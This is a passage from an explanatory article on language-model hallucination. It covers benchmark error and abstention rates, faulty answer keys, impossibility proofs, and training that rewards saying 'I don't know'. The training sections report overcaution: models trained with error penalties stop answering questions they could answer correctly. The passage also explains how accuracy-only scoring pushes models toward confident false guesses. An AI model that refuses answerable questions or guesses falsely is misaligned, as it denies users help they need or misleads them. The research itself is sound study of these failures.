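| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (February 2026) | 55% | 22% | 77% | 29% | 50% |
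| Gemini 4 Argon (September 2026) | 50% | 8% | 58% | 13% | 15% |

Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy comes from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, which puts it 14 points above Grok 4's. Argon's results come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The middle row combines an accuracy five points above Argon's with the net score of 33 that Artificial Analysis reported. That row agrees with the 38-point drop in guess rate in The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

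In ten months, Google cut its models' wrong answers by about four fifths, while their accuracy fell by three points. The entire reduction came from models abstaining more often, not from their knowing more of the answers. A later section describes training that can teach models to abstain.

Anthropic's models improved in almost the opposite way. The guess rate rose from 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus to 57% for Fable 5.2, but accuracy rose from 36% to 79%, which left far fewer questions to guess on. As a result, the error rate among answers fell from about 46% to 13%, even though Fable answered a larger share of the questions. The two scores come from different versions of the test, but the new version is harder for most models, so the comparison probably understates the improvement. Outsiders can't tell whether Fable knows more because it is larger, had better training text or reasons longer.

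People who argue about "scaling" are therefore often arguing about different questions. There is good evidence for expecting larger models to know more, and also for doubting that size will stop them from guessing. For a hospital or a law firm, greater knowledge is more valuable than less guessing because it doesn't require the model to leave more questions unanswered, but further gains depend on learning ever rarer facts.

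### How many halvings are left

Suppose a hospital wants no more than one wrong answer in 10,000, or 0.01%. Fable's 12% error rate would have to halve about ten times to reach that level, since ten halvings divide it by 1,024, to just under 0.012%. Reaching 0.2%, which would be low enough for the hospital whose doctors check the summaries, would take about six halvings.

How long this takes depends on how quickly the error rate halves. Between Claude 4.1 Opus in August 2025 and Fable 5.2 about 15 months later, the error rate among answers fell by a factor of 3.5. That is about 1.8 halvings, or one roughly every eight months. If that pace continued, the rate would reach 0.2% around the beginning of 2031 and 0.01% toward the end of 2033. If each halving took 18 months, the rate would not reach 0.01% until about 2042.

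This line is drawn through two points from two versions of a test, which is too little evidence for planning high-stakes uses such as a pharmacy. Good evidence for a steady halving time would require testing several generations of models on the same questions, with coverage held constant. Otherwise, a developer could halve its models' error rate just by making them abstain more often. Google's series gives a halving time of about six months, but coverage fell from 94% to 58% over the series.

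It would also help to know that every important kind of error is shrinking. Suppose that 11 of the 12 percentage points of error come from guesses about obscure facts, which halve every eight months, and the remaining point comes from misread questions, which never improves. The total would go from 12% to 6.5%, then 3.8%, 2.4%, 1.7% and 1.3%. The first few steps resemble steady halving, but the rate never falls below 1%. Nobody could distinguish this case from the hopeful one using today's scores, because models are still at the stage where both cases give similar error rates.

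Rare facts are another reason for doubt. If each halving of the error rate requires a model to learn facts that appear half as often as the previous ones, the same effort will yield smaller and smaller improvements. However, progress since BLOOM has been much faster than the 2023 trend implied, and a model that can look facts up doesn't need to memorize them.

Low error rates are harder to measure because testers replace the easy questions once models get nearly every question right, as Artificial Analysis did in October. This keeps the test useful for ranking models, but it means that nobody tracks the error rate on a fixed set of questions as it falls from 1% to 0.1%, the range that matters most to a hospital. A test of 3,000 questions is also too small to measure an error rate of 0.01%.

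### When the test is wrong

Answer keys contain mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and the model got the right final answer on 49. Several of those 49 were first marked wrong because of errors in the human solutions, which the model had found.

The more accurate a model is, the more its measured error rate reflects mistakes in the benchmark's answer key. If 2% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that gets 40% of the questions wrong will appear to get about 41% wrong. But a model that gets 0.1% wrong will appear to get about 2.1% wrong, and nearly all of its recorded errors will be mistakes in the key.

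Selecting hard questions makes wrong answer keys more common. If a question's key is wrong, good models will seem to fail it, so it will look difficult and be kept. Imagine 10,000 draft questions, 200 of them with a wrong key. A filter that keeps only the questions models get "wrong" might keep 30% of the 9,800 sound questions, or 2,940, and all 200 faulty ones. The share of faulty questions would rise from 2% to more than 6%.

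Faulty answer keys may explain why Gemini 4 Argon's guess rate fell from 15% on the old questions to 4% on the new ones, while GPT-6 Astra's barely moved, from 51% to 50%. Argon got only about 8% of the old questions wrong, so faulty keys could have caused a large share of its errors. They would have caused a smaller share of GPT-6 Astra's, which got 18% or 19% wrong. The corrections in version 1.1 would then have helped Argon most. This explanation is speculative because many questions changed at once and the firm's description of the new version doesn't say how many were corrected. Whatever the cause, a buyer who read Argon's September score would have judged the model very differently from one who read its October score.

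Graders make mistakes too, and some of their rules are arbitrary. In the grading instructions that Jackson and colleagues published, "100.2 million" is correct when the key is "100 million", but "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the key is 28. An answer that gives a software version as "1.5" instead of "1.5.0" is graded incorrect, and so counts as a hallucination, although the instructions describe it as "correct but incomplete". The rules can also be lenient. A reply that denies knowing who proposed a thought experiment but then suggests two names, one of them wrong, counts as an abstention.

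The graders also change. Jackson and colleagues originally chose a Google model because it agreed best with human graders. In August 2026 the firm switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, again for its agreement with people. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that this and other changes moved most models by less than a point on its overall index, and one by 2.7 points. But the index averages many tests, so the effect on AA-Omniscience alone could have been larger. None of this matters much when comparing models that are 20 points apart, but it would ruin an attempt to determine whether a model is wrong 0.1% or 0.3% of the time.

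### Errors in ordinary use

The questions in AA-Omniscience are also much harder than most questions people ask. A model that misses an expert's question about an obscure statute may still correctly state the length of a standard lease. So Fable's 13% is probably too high an estimate for everyday questions, at least when replies are as short as those in the test.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it published error rates for prompts typical of actual ChatGPT conversations, with web search turned on. With reasoning, 4.8% of GPT-5's responses contained at least one major factual error, against 22% for o3. Without reasoning, the figure for GPT-5 was 11.6%. In December 2025 the company reported errors in about 6% of responses from GPT-5.2 and about 9% from GPT-5.1. Since these figures came from a separate evaluation, they don't show that GPT-5.2 was worse than GPT-5.

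In March 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 on prompts where users had complained of factual errors. Its individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2, released about three months earlier, and its full responses were 18% less likely to contain any error. At that pace, the share of claims that are false would halve in about five months, while the share of responses containing an error would take about ten. A forecast of when models will be good enough can therefore shift by years depending on which measure is extrapolated.

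These figures predate the GPT-6 models, and they come from OpenAI using models to grade its own products. In the GPT-5 evaluation, people who checked the grading model's verdicts on individual claims agreed with it about 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grading model tended to catch more real errors than the people did. That may well be true, but this much disagreement makes 4.8% a rough figure.

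A hospital or law firm needs to know the error rate in its own field, which even a precise average over ChatGPT's traffic would not show, because that traffic includes many recipes and homework questions. The average can hide a serious weakness in one field. If 2% of prompts were about medication, and a fifth of the responses to those were wrong, they would add only 0.4 percentage points to the overall rate. The top-scoring model also differs by subject. In the November 2025 tests, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, Grok 4 in health and GPT-5.1 in business.

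## Working out what the impossibility proofs rule out

Test scores measure how often models are wrong today, but they can't show whether errors will stop falling before they are rare enough for a hospital or a court. Several researchers have tried to answer that question with mathematical proofs, some with "inevitable" or "impossibility" in their titles. The proofs are mathematically correct, but each uses its own definition of an error and its own assumptions about the model. They rule out much less than their titles suggest for a model that answers a narrow range of questions and may abstain.

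### Why imitating text leads to made-up facts

Text that is a good prediction of what people write is often false. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a sentence that begins "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful, because people often write sentences like this. But a program that makes up new sentences of the same kind will nearly always be wrong, because nearly all the possible sentences describe lunches that never happened.

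Their proof covers arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from other facts, such as a stranger's lunch or birthday. It assumes that everything in the training text is true, that plausible falsehoods greatly outnumber truths, and that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than another. Assuming error-free text makes the result stronger, because real training text contains mistakes that a model can also pick up.

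The proof also assumes that the model is calibrated, which here means that its probabilities of generating statements match, on average, how often those statements appear in text that people write. This differs from the usual sense, in which a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model generates each of a group of statements with a probability of one in a million, those statements should on average each make up a millionth of real text. A model that states birthdays much more or much less often than people do isn't calibrated in this sense.

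To work out how often such a model errs, Kalai and Vempala need to know how many true facts the training text left out. They can't count those facts directly, but they can estimate their share with a method that Kalai and colleagues credit to Alan Turing. If a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies, and 50 of them are the only one of their species in the catch, the chance that her next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 5%. This is because a butterfly picked at random from the catch has a 50 in 1,000 chance of belonging to a species absent from the other 999, and comparing a new butterfly with all 1,000 is almost the same situation. Statisticians call this probability of meeting something new the missing mass.

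Birthdays work the same way. If 20% of the birthday mentions in the training text are for people whose birthday appears there only once, about 20% of future mentions will be for people whose birthday the model has never seen. A calibrated model will state dates for these people as often as human writers do. But it has no information about which date is right, so it will be wrong 364 times out of 365, and its overall error rate will be about 20%.

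Kalai and colleagues call facts that appear only once in the training data "singletons". Singletons matter in the proof because their number indicates how many other facts are missing from the data. The model doesn't necessarily get the singletons themselves wrong, and a model with a perfect memory would get them all right.

### Generating statements is harder than judging them

The 2024 proof covers a model that writes text without a question to answer. Kalai and colleagues extended the proof to models that receive questions and may abstain, deriving the extension from a more general result about judging whether a statement is valid.

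"Why Language Models Hallucinate" shows how to turn any language model into a judge of whether statements are valid. The judge is tested on a mix of statements. Half are valid, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. The judge accepts a statement if the model would generate it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the total number of plausible falsehoods, and rejects it otherwise.

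When the judge accepts a falsehood, the model generates that falsehood with a probability above 1/|E|. Each falsehood makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the judge's.

The judge can also reject a valid statement because the model gives it a low probability. Low-probability statements make up some share of the training text, where they are all valid, and in a calibrated model's output they make up the same share. But the valid ones can account for very little of that output, because there are few of them and the model generates each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. Nearly all the rest must be false. Adding up both kinds of mistake gives:

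model's error rate ≥ 2 × judge's error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. δ (delta) measures miscalibration as the difference between how often statements the judge accepts appear in the model's output and how often they appear in the training text. The error rate in this formula is the share of all responses, including abstentions, that are false.

The formula connects hallucination to a problem that statisticians have studied for decades. The judge rarely errs on spelling, but an unseen birthday follows no pattern that it could learn. The model would do no worse if the true date were drawn at random after training. The judge can only guess, so it is wrong half the time. The formula doubles that rate, so for people whose birthdays it has never seen, a calibrated model is wrong nearly every time it states a date.

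### Putting numbers on the birthday bound

Combining this result with the missing-mass estimate gives a bound that holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

*N* is the number of training examples, and *s* is the share that are singletons. In the birthday case, each question has 364 wrong answers and two acceptable ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the second term is 2/364, or about 0.5%. The third term allows for chance, because a small sample gives a poor estimate of what is missing.

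Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that comes close to the bound. It memorizes every birthday in the training text. For everyone else, it abstains as often as human writers would and otherwise picks a date at random. With 99% probability its error rate is no higher than the figure in the last column:

| Training examples | Singletons | Allowance for chance | Lower bound, before subtracting δ | Error rate a calibrated model can achieve |
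|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 20% | 1.5% | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 1 million | 20% | 11.8% | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100,000 | 20% | 32.9% | none | 24.1% |

With 100 million examples, the best calibrated model therefore errs on between 18% and about 20% of birthday questions. The 7.7% in the second row is a weaker lower bound, not evidence that a model trained on less text errs less. With 100,000 examples, the proof establishes no minimum error rate. The short version of the rule, that 20% singletons imply at least 20% errors, leaves out these corrections.

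The 20% figure is an illustration, since nobody has counted how many birthdays appear only once in a commercial model's training text. But Kalai and colleagues cite later experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the relationship between such singletons, calibration and hallucination.

### How further training escapes the bound

A model can get below the bound by being miscalibrated. For the error rate in the first row of the table to fall to 0.2%, the miscalibration δ would have to be at least 17.8 percentage points.

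Miscalibration in the proof's sense need not be a serious defect. A model that memorizes every birthday it has seen and replies "I don't know" about everyone else never states a false date. It is miscalibrated only because it abstains far more often than its training text does, since people who write about birthdays nearly always give the date. Its confidence could still match its accuracy perfectly. The title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* is misleading for anyone who takes "calibrated" in its usual sense, because the proof does not show that a model that accurately estimates its own reliability must state falsehoods.

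Pretraining pushes δ toward zero. If a model gave its likely statements too much or too little probability in total, multiplying all those probabilities by a common factor would improve its predictions, and pretraining tends to make such improvements. Later training optimizes for other goals and does not require the model to abstain only as often as people do.

For this reason the researchers themselves deny that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and Vempala say so in their introduction, and a passage in OpenAI's 2025 preprint of the later work begins "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", meaning models that have had only pretraining. The preprint's counterexample is a program that answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and colleagues' argument about tests that reward guessing is separate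 from the theorem.

The counterexample is correct, but it doesn't show that developers can train a useful language model to behave like this. Unlike a database program, a language model has no table of entries to check.

### Why invented references need another explanation

Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, but the singleton bound does not explain them. Authors and publishers want people to notice their work, so even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on the author's web page, in a CV and in several indexes. Kalai and Vempala conclude that few references are singletons, except perhaps very recent ones, and that there is no statistical reason why pretraining should make models invent references.

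The same reasoning probably covers many court opinions, which appear in legal databases and in later opinions that cite them. An unpublished order from a small court may be a singleton, but the bound gives no reason to expect a model to make up a case in a well-documented area of law.

Kalai and colleagues suggest that the fault lies in how the model represents the information. Their simplest example is a trigram model, an old kind of program that predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of" in both cases. It has no way to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", so it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. A model that uses more of the sentence doesn't have this problem.

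Counting letters is a more recent case. In ten trials reported in OpenAI's preprint, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The model receives words in chunks such as "EEP", which hide the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

Engineers can fix errors of this type by using a better model or having the model look up the answer. The theorems set no minimum rate for these errors, but they don't guarantee that the next model will avoid them.

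### The diagonal argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) ask in *Hallucination is Inevitable* whether anyone could eliminate errors completely. In their set-up, every question has exactly one correct answer, and a model hallucinates if it gets at least one question wrong at every stage of its training. They assume little about the model except that a computer can train and run it.

Their method goes back to Georg Cantor's proof that some infinite sets are larger than others. Write the models in a list, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate model, and write all possible questions across the top. Then invent a set of true answers that differs from model 1's answer to question 1, from model 2's answer to question 2, and so on down the diagonal. Every model on the list is now wrong at least once. To make every model wrong infinitely often, choose a true answer to each question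 that differs from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list. With numbers as answers, it could look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Model 3 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Truth: diagonal answer plus one | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Truth: largest answer so far plus one | 5 | 8 | 10 |

In the last row, model 1 is wrong on every question, model 2 is certain to be wrong from question 2 onward, and model 3 from question 3 onward. The same construction works against any program, so no computable model can match every computable truth.

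The argument uses nothing specific to language models. It applies equally to a tax calculator or a database, so it can't support Marcus's view that the design of language models in particular makes them unreliable.

The 2024 proof also depends on a truth constructed to contradict the models. In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Bowen Xu (2025), who was not involved in the 2024 paper, compares this to a tester who asks what 1 + 1 is. When the model answers 2, the tester says the answer is 3. After more training the model answers 3, and the tester says it is 4. Any model would fail this test, but drug doses and court opinions don't change to contradict a model's answers.

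Bowen Xu adds that real questions and answers have limited length, so there are finitely many, and a large enough training set could in theory contain them all. He also objects to counting "I don't know" as an error, which the 2024 definition does because it allows only one correct answer. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They reply that once a model answers any question outside its training data, that answer is wrong in some possible world. That is true, but a hospital only needs the model to be right in the actual world.

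Xu and colleagues identify some tasks that models must fail. For example, no existing model has time to list every 50-letter string from a two-letter alphabet, because there are about a quadrillion of them. A model can still avoid a false answer by saying that the task is too long. Xu and colleagues also list as a limitation that their theorem does not account for errors on problems within a model's computing ability. Those problems include looking up a dose and answering most of the factual questions that doctors and lawyers ask.

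The paper nevertheless concludes that language models can't be used automatically for safety-critical decisions without external aids, such as a knowledge base or human control. That may be good advice, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, which gives no error rate. Xu and colleagues also say that their main theorem doesn't apply to a model that draws on outside knowledge, as many current products do.

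### How infinitely many errors can still be rare

Suppose that half of all queries are question 1, a quarter are question 2, an eighth are question 3, and so on without end. A model that gets only the first 20 questions right is wrong on infinitely many questions, but on only about one query in a million. Suzuki and colleagues use this property of infinite sets to show that the diagonal argument is compatible with an arbitrarily low error rate.

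Their own theorem assumes that every answer in the training data is acceptable, that the training questions come from the same distribution as users' questions, and that there are enough training questions. Knowing in advance how many are enough also requires some information about how long users' questions tend to be.

The proof relies on a simple program that stores pairs of questions and answers. Long questions are rare, and there are only finitely many short ones, so with enough data the program will have stored an answer to almost anything a user asks. It returns an empty reply to any other question. If an empty reply counts as an abstention, the program never states a falsehood, even with little data, and more data lets it answer more questions.

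The amount of training data needed is huge, though. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10<sup>28</sup> possible strings of just 20 characters, while models train on trillions of tokens. Suzuki and colleagues prove that without further assumptions a better training method would not help much, because every method has a worst case in which a model trained on too little data is wrong at least half the time on average.

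They explain that these numbers don't describe real models, because real language has structure that reduces the amount of data needed, but they don't estimate the reduction. Their theorem therefore refutes the claim that the diagonal argument makes frequent errors unavoidable, but it isn't evidence that errors will become rare.

### Avoiding falsehoods or covering every truth

In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) ask whether a model can avoid falsehoods and still be able to produce every true statement. They build on *Language Generation in the Limit*, in which Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) describe learning as a game.

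In the game, an opponent secretly chooses a set of valid statements from a possibly infinite list of candidate sets and reveals its members one at a time. After each one, the learner must produce a valid statement that the opponent hasn't revealed yet. Nobody tells the learner whether it succeeded. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that in general no learner can work out which set the opponent chose. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that, for any list, the learner can still reach a point after which everything it produces is valid.

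*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes a method in which the learner keeps only candidate sets that contain every example so far and arranges them in a chain, each inside the one before. It then produces a statement from a set far along the chain. After enough examples, the true set is on the chain and every later set is a subset of it, so the statement is valid. But the learner may draw its statements from a smaller and smaller part of the true set.

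A simplified version of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's example with number sequences shows why. Suppose the true set is either all whole numbers, including the negative ones, or only those from some starting point upward. The examples so far go down to −40. If the learner produces −41, it may be wrong, because the set may start at −40. It can avoid errors by never going below the lowest number it has seen. But if the true set is all whole numbers, it will then always leave out infinitely many valid ones. More examples don't solve this, because they never show what is outside the set.

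Kalavasis and colleagues proved that this conflict is general. They call a learner consistent if its chance of producing anything invalid falls toward zero as it gets more training data, and say it has breadth if it can eventually produce every valid statement it hasn't seen. For most lists of candidate sets, a large class of models, including those that predict the next token, cannot achieve both.

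Giving the learner examples of false statements, labelled as false, removes this limit. An example labelling −41 as outside the set would have shown that the set started at −40. Kalavasis and colleagues show that, with such examples, a learner can achieve both consistency and breadth for any list whose items can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. They suggest that feedback after pretraining can provide these examples, since it often identifies which of a model's responses were bad.

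Breadth is also much more than most users need, and it is different from coverage. A model that always gave a dose in the same standard sentence would lack breadth, because it could never produce the many other correct wordings, but it could still answer every question about doses.

### The open world and conflicting knowledge

Suzuki and colleagues' theorem requires users' questions to resemble the training data. Bowen Xu argues that nobody can count on that outside a closed setting. He uses Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that is fed at the same time every day and expects this to continue, until one day the farmer slaughters it. Any finite set of observations fits many different rules, so the learner can't be sure it has picked the one that will hold in the future.

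He separates errors about facts in the training data, which developers can in principle correct, from errors in generalizing to new cases, which he considers inevitable. In his view, abstaining on every new case wouldn't solve the problem, because it would turn the model into a database. A machine that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself should be able to work out 1 × 2. Training a second model to catch the first one's errors wouldn't solve it either, since the second model also has to generalize to new cases.

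This is a reasonable argument against expecting perfection from any learner, but it also applies to doctors and lawyers, and it gives no error rate. Bowen Xu himself accepts that in restricted fields, more data and careful engineering can often make hallucinations "rare or negligible".

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks for a limit in how a model's parts combine what they have learned. In one example, a user asks about the outcome of trade talks, but the model's training covered only the talks and not how they ended. Inventing an agreement would satisfy the user but be false, while answering only "I don't know" would leave out what the model had learned about the talks. He proves that when parts of a model compete over the same fact, no way of combining them can meet four requirements at once: reporting their information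 truthfully, adding no unjustified confidence, using every relevant part and giving the best possible answer.

The paper's theorems concern excess confidence, which can accompany a correct answer, and the conflict disappears when the parts don't compete. Despite its title, the paper does not claim to be "a proof that every model or every query must fail". Karpowicz also proves that under certain conditions a computer can check whether an answer stays within the supplied evidence, though the answer may still be false if the evidence is false.

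### Which proofs matter for a narrow use

Suppose a hospital pharmacy wants a model to answer questions about a few hundred drugs from memory and lets it abstain. The diagonal argument doesn't rule this out, because there are finitely many such questions of practical length, and a large enough table could hold the right answer to each. The conflict between consistency and breadth doesn't rule it out either, because the pharmacists don't need the model to be able to produce every true sentence about drugs.

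The singleton result still matters because it limits how many questions a model can answer reliably. If 20% of the pharmacists' questions concern arbitrary facts that were missing from the training text, the model can answer those correctly only by luck. It can keep its error rate low by abstaining on them, but then it will answer at most about 80% of the questions. Supplying documents that contain the missing facts would raise that limit. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument that a model must misstate a document it has been given, because in principle one can compare its output with the document and discard any mismatches. Their bound therefore doesn't apply to the record summaries in the earlier hospital example.

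The open-world argument matters because drug information changes. If one entry in 1,000 changes each month and the training text is six months old, about 0.6% of what the model learned is out of date, three times the 0.2% error rate that the hospital in the earlier example could tolerate. Bowen Xu doesn't count outdated facts as hallucinations, but an outdated dose can still harm a patient. Abstention helps little here, because the old dose may appear hundreds of times in the training text with no sign that it has changed.

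None of the proofs shows how well a trained model can recognize the questions it can't answer. Suppose the pharmacy's model gets the other 80% of questions right and abstains on 95% of those about missing facts. It then guesses on 1% of all questions, and about 1.2% of its answers are false. To reduce that to 0.2%, it would have to abstain on about 99.2% of the questions about missing facts. No theorem rules out such a rate or shows that training can achieve it.

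## Training models to say they do not know

The pharmacy's model in the last section had to abstain on about 99% of the questions it couldn't answer. Developers can train models to abstain more often, but most of the tests they use to compare models reward guessing.

### Why guessing wins under accuracy scoring

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions with four options each, and both know 60 of the answers. One leaves the other 40 blank and scores 60. The other guesses on those 40, gets about 10 right and scores about 70. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy places the guessing model higher, although it gave about 30 false answers and the other model gave none.

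Lucky guesses are rarer on questions without answer options, but the incentive to guess is the same. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best reply on any test that marks replies only as right or wrong, however unsure the model is.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten influential tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a model rate replies out of ten. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations.

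In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) makes the same complaint about four other tests, and adds that developers also train models on one of them, a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K. The incentive to guess then directly affects the model's weights as well as the choice of which model to release. Ravikumar cites Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, though that average covers only two pairs of models.

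### The confidence threshold

The obvious remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses *L* points, the confidence threshold from the first section is *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.75 for a penalty of 3 and 0.9 for a penalty of 9. With a penalty of 3, a model that is 70% sure should abstain, because answering would earn 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points on average. At 80% it should answer, because it would earn 0.2 points on average. A tester can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving *t* points for an abstention and none for a wrong answer.

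If a model is well calibrated and answers only when its confidence is above a threshold of 0.9, fewer than 10% of its answers will be wrong. The share will usually be far lower, because the model will be well over 90% sure of most of its answers. To guarantee the 0.2% error rate that the hospital in the earlier example could tolerate, the threshold would have to be 0.998, which corresponds to a penalty of 499.

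The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the question. Horokh and Rizzo's notes on a lecture by Kalai, *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (2026), give the example of a birthday. Getting one wrong is usually harmless, but not when a hospital uses it to verify a patient's treatment.

### Answering twice

Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects a simple remedy for hallucination. They gave the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA to four leading models of the time. Each model answered every question twice, and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the system returned the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The published table gives accuracy and net score (right minus wrong), from which the share of wrong answers follows by subtraction:

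| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with the remedy | Wrong with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The remedy removed two thirds of Gemini's wrong answers, but it also removed some right ones, because the model doesn't always give the same answer even when its first one is right. It removed 10 right answers for every 19 wrong ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good (10 ÷ 19), and for the other three models the threshold is lower still. Accuracy scoring doesn't penalize wrong answers, so it counts the remedy as a loss of ten points, and a developer who wanted the highest accuracy would reject it.

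### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues then repeated the test with an "open rubric", meaning that each question included the scoring rule. When there was no penalty for errors, the models were free to guess, and the remedy changed to picking the better of two answers. This raised Gemini's accuracy slightly, from 71% to 73%. When a wrong answer lost 1 point, the remedy raised Gemini's net score from 46 to 55. The remedy improved all four models' scores at every penalty, so a developer could adopt it without dropping in the rankings.

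Stating the penalty also raised net scores without the remedy. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's net score rose from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22.

Results from GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, give some idea of how well a model can choose when to abstain. When the question included no scoring rule, it got 16% right and 21% wrong and abstained on 63%. When told that errors carried no penalty, it answered nearly everything and got 22% right and 77% wrong. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of its original answers. So its abstentions were mostly sensible, even though more than half of the answers it originally chose to give were false.

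The results were poor at higher penalties, which are the ones that matter for high-stakes uses. Without the remedy, all four leading models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. In all but one case, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough.

Real users also rarely state a penalty for wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A model that abstains properly only when a question includes a scoring rule would still mislead a patient who just asks about a drug.

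### Rewarding abstention in training

Developers can also train a model to abstain without being told to. In one method, the developer asks the model each training question many times. If the model never answers a question correctly, the developer replaces the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know", then trains the model on the edited data.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried this as a baseline in *TruthRL*, with 256 attempts per question. It reduced errors, but the model also began to abstain on questions it could answer. On GSM8K, which was not part of the training, it went from solving 83% of problems to solving 2%, and it abstained on 91%.

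Their own method uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to the same question, and a grading program gives a reward of +1 for each right answer, 0 for each abstention and −1 for each wrong answer. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make replies with above-average rewards for that group more likely.

Suppose a group of replies contains one "I don't know" and one false answer. If the reward only distinguishes right answers from everything else, both replies get −1 and the model learns nothing. If the reward has three levels, with abstention ranked between right and false answers, the abstention scores above the group's average and the model becomes more likely to abstain on such questions. If the other reply is right, the abstention scores below average and the model learns to answer instead.

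Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and tested how well it answered four sets of questions from memory. Before this training, the model got an average of 32% right and 53% wrong. Training with the two-level reward raised these figures to 37% and 63%, and the model stopped abstaining. With the three-level reward, it got 31% right, almost as many as before training, and only 21% wrong. However, 40% of the answers it gave were false.

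In a separate test where the models were given documents, the researchers picked out questions that almost no method could answer. The trained model abstained on 84.5% of these and gave false answers to the rest. That is a large improvement on models trained only for accuracy, some of which gave false answers to nearly all of them, but it is well short of the 99% that the pharmacy needs.

*TIAR* (2026) points out that rewards of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer teach a model to answer only when it is more than 50% confident. It proposes varying the reward for abstaining according to how often the model's attempts at a question succeed, from +1 if they all fail to −1 if they all succeed. Wei and colleagues tried a simpler change in a setting where the model was given documents, raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5. Wrong answers fell from 19% to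 16% of questions, but right answers fell further, from 57% to 51%.

### When a model learns to refuse everything

A higher penalty would suit medicine better, but it can make training fail completely. *KARL* (2026) describes how even the three-level reward can lead a model to abstain on every question. Once all the replies in a group are abstentions, they earn the same reward, so the model has nothing more to learn from.

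Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show how fast this can happen. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points on average. Within ten training steps, the model's typical probability of answering an easy question, measured on a set of 500, fell from 100% to below 1%. When the researchers forced it to answer those questions, it still got at least 94% right.

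This happens because penalties on hard questions lower the model's general tendency to answer, even when questions are easy. A model that rarely answers earns few of the rewards that would reverse the trend. Developers usually add a training term that pulls a model back toward its original behavior, but Che and colleagues prove that this pull weakens along with the reward signal. When they trained a model without rewards or penalties on the hard questions, it kept answering the easy ones.

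The failure is easy to miss because the average reward rises from a negative number toward zero as the model stops answering. A larger, seven-billion-parameter model also stopped answering within ten steps and started again only after more than 6,000. Che and colleagues think TruthRL avoided the problem because its penalty was only 1 and its training questions, which came with documents, may have been easy enough for answering to earn a positive reward on average.

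### Rewarding accurate confidence

Their solution is to remove the option of abstaining during training. The model must answer every question and also report a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. Its reward is:

reward = 2*y* + 1 − (*y* − *c*)²

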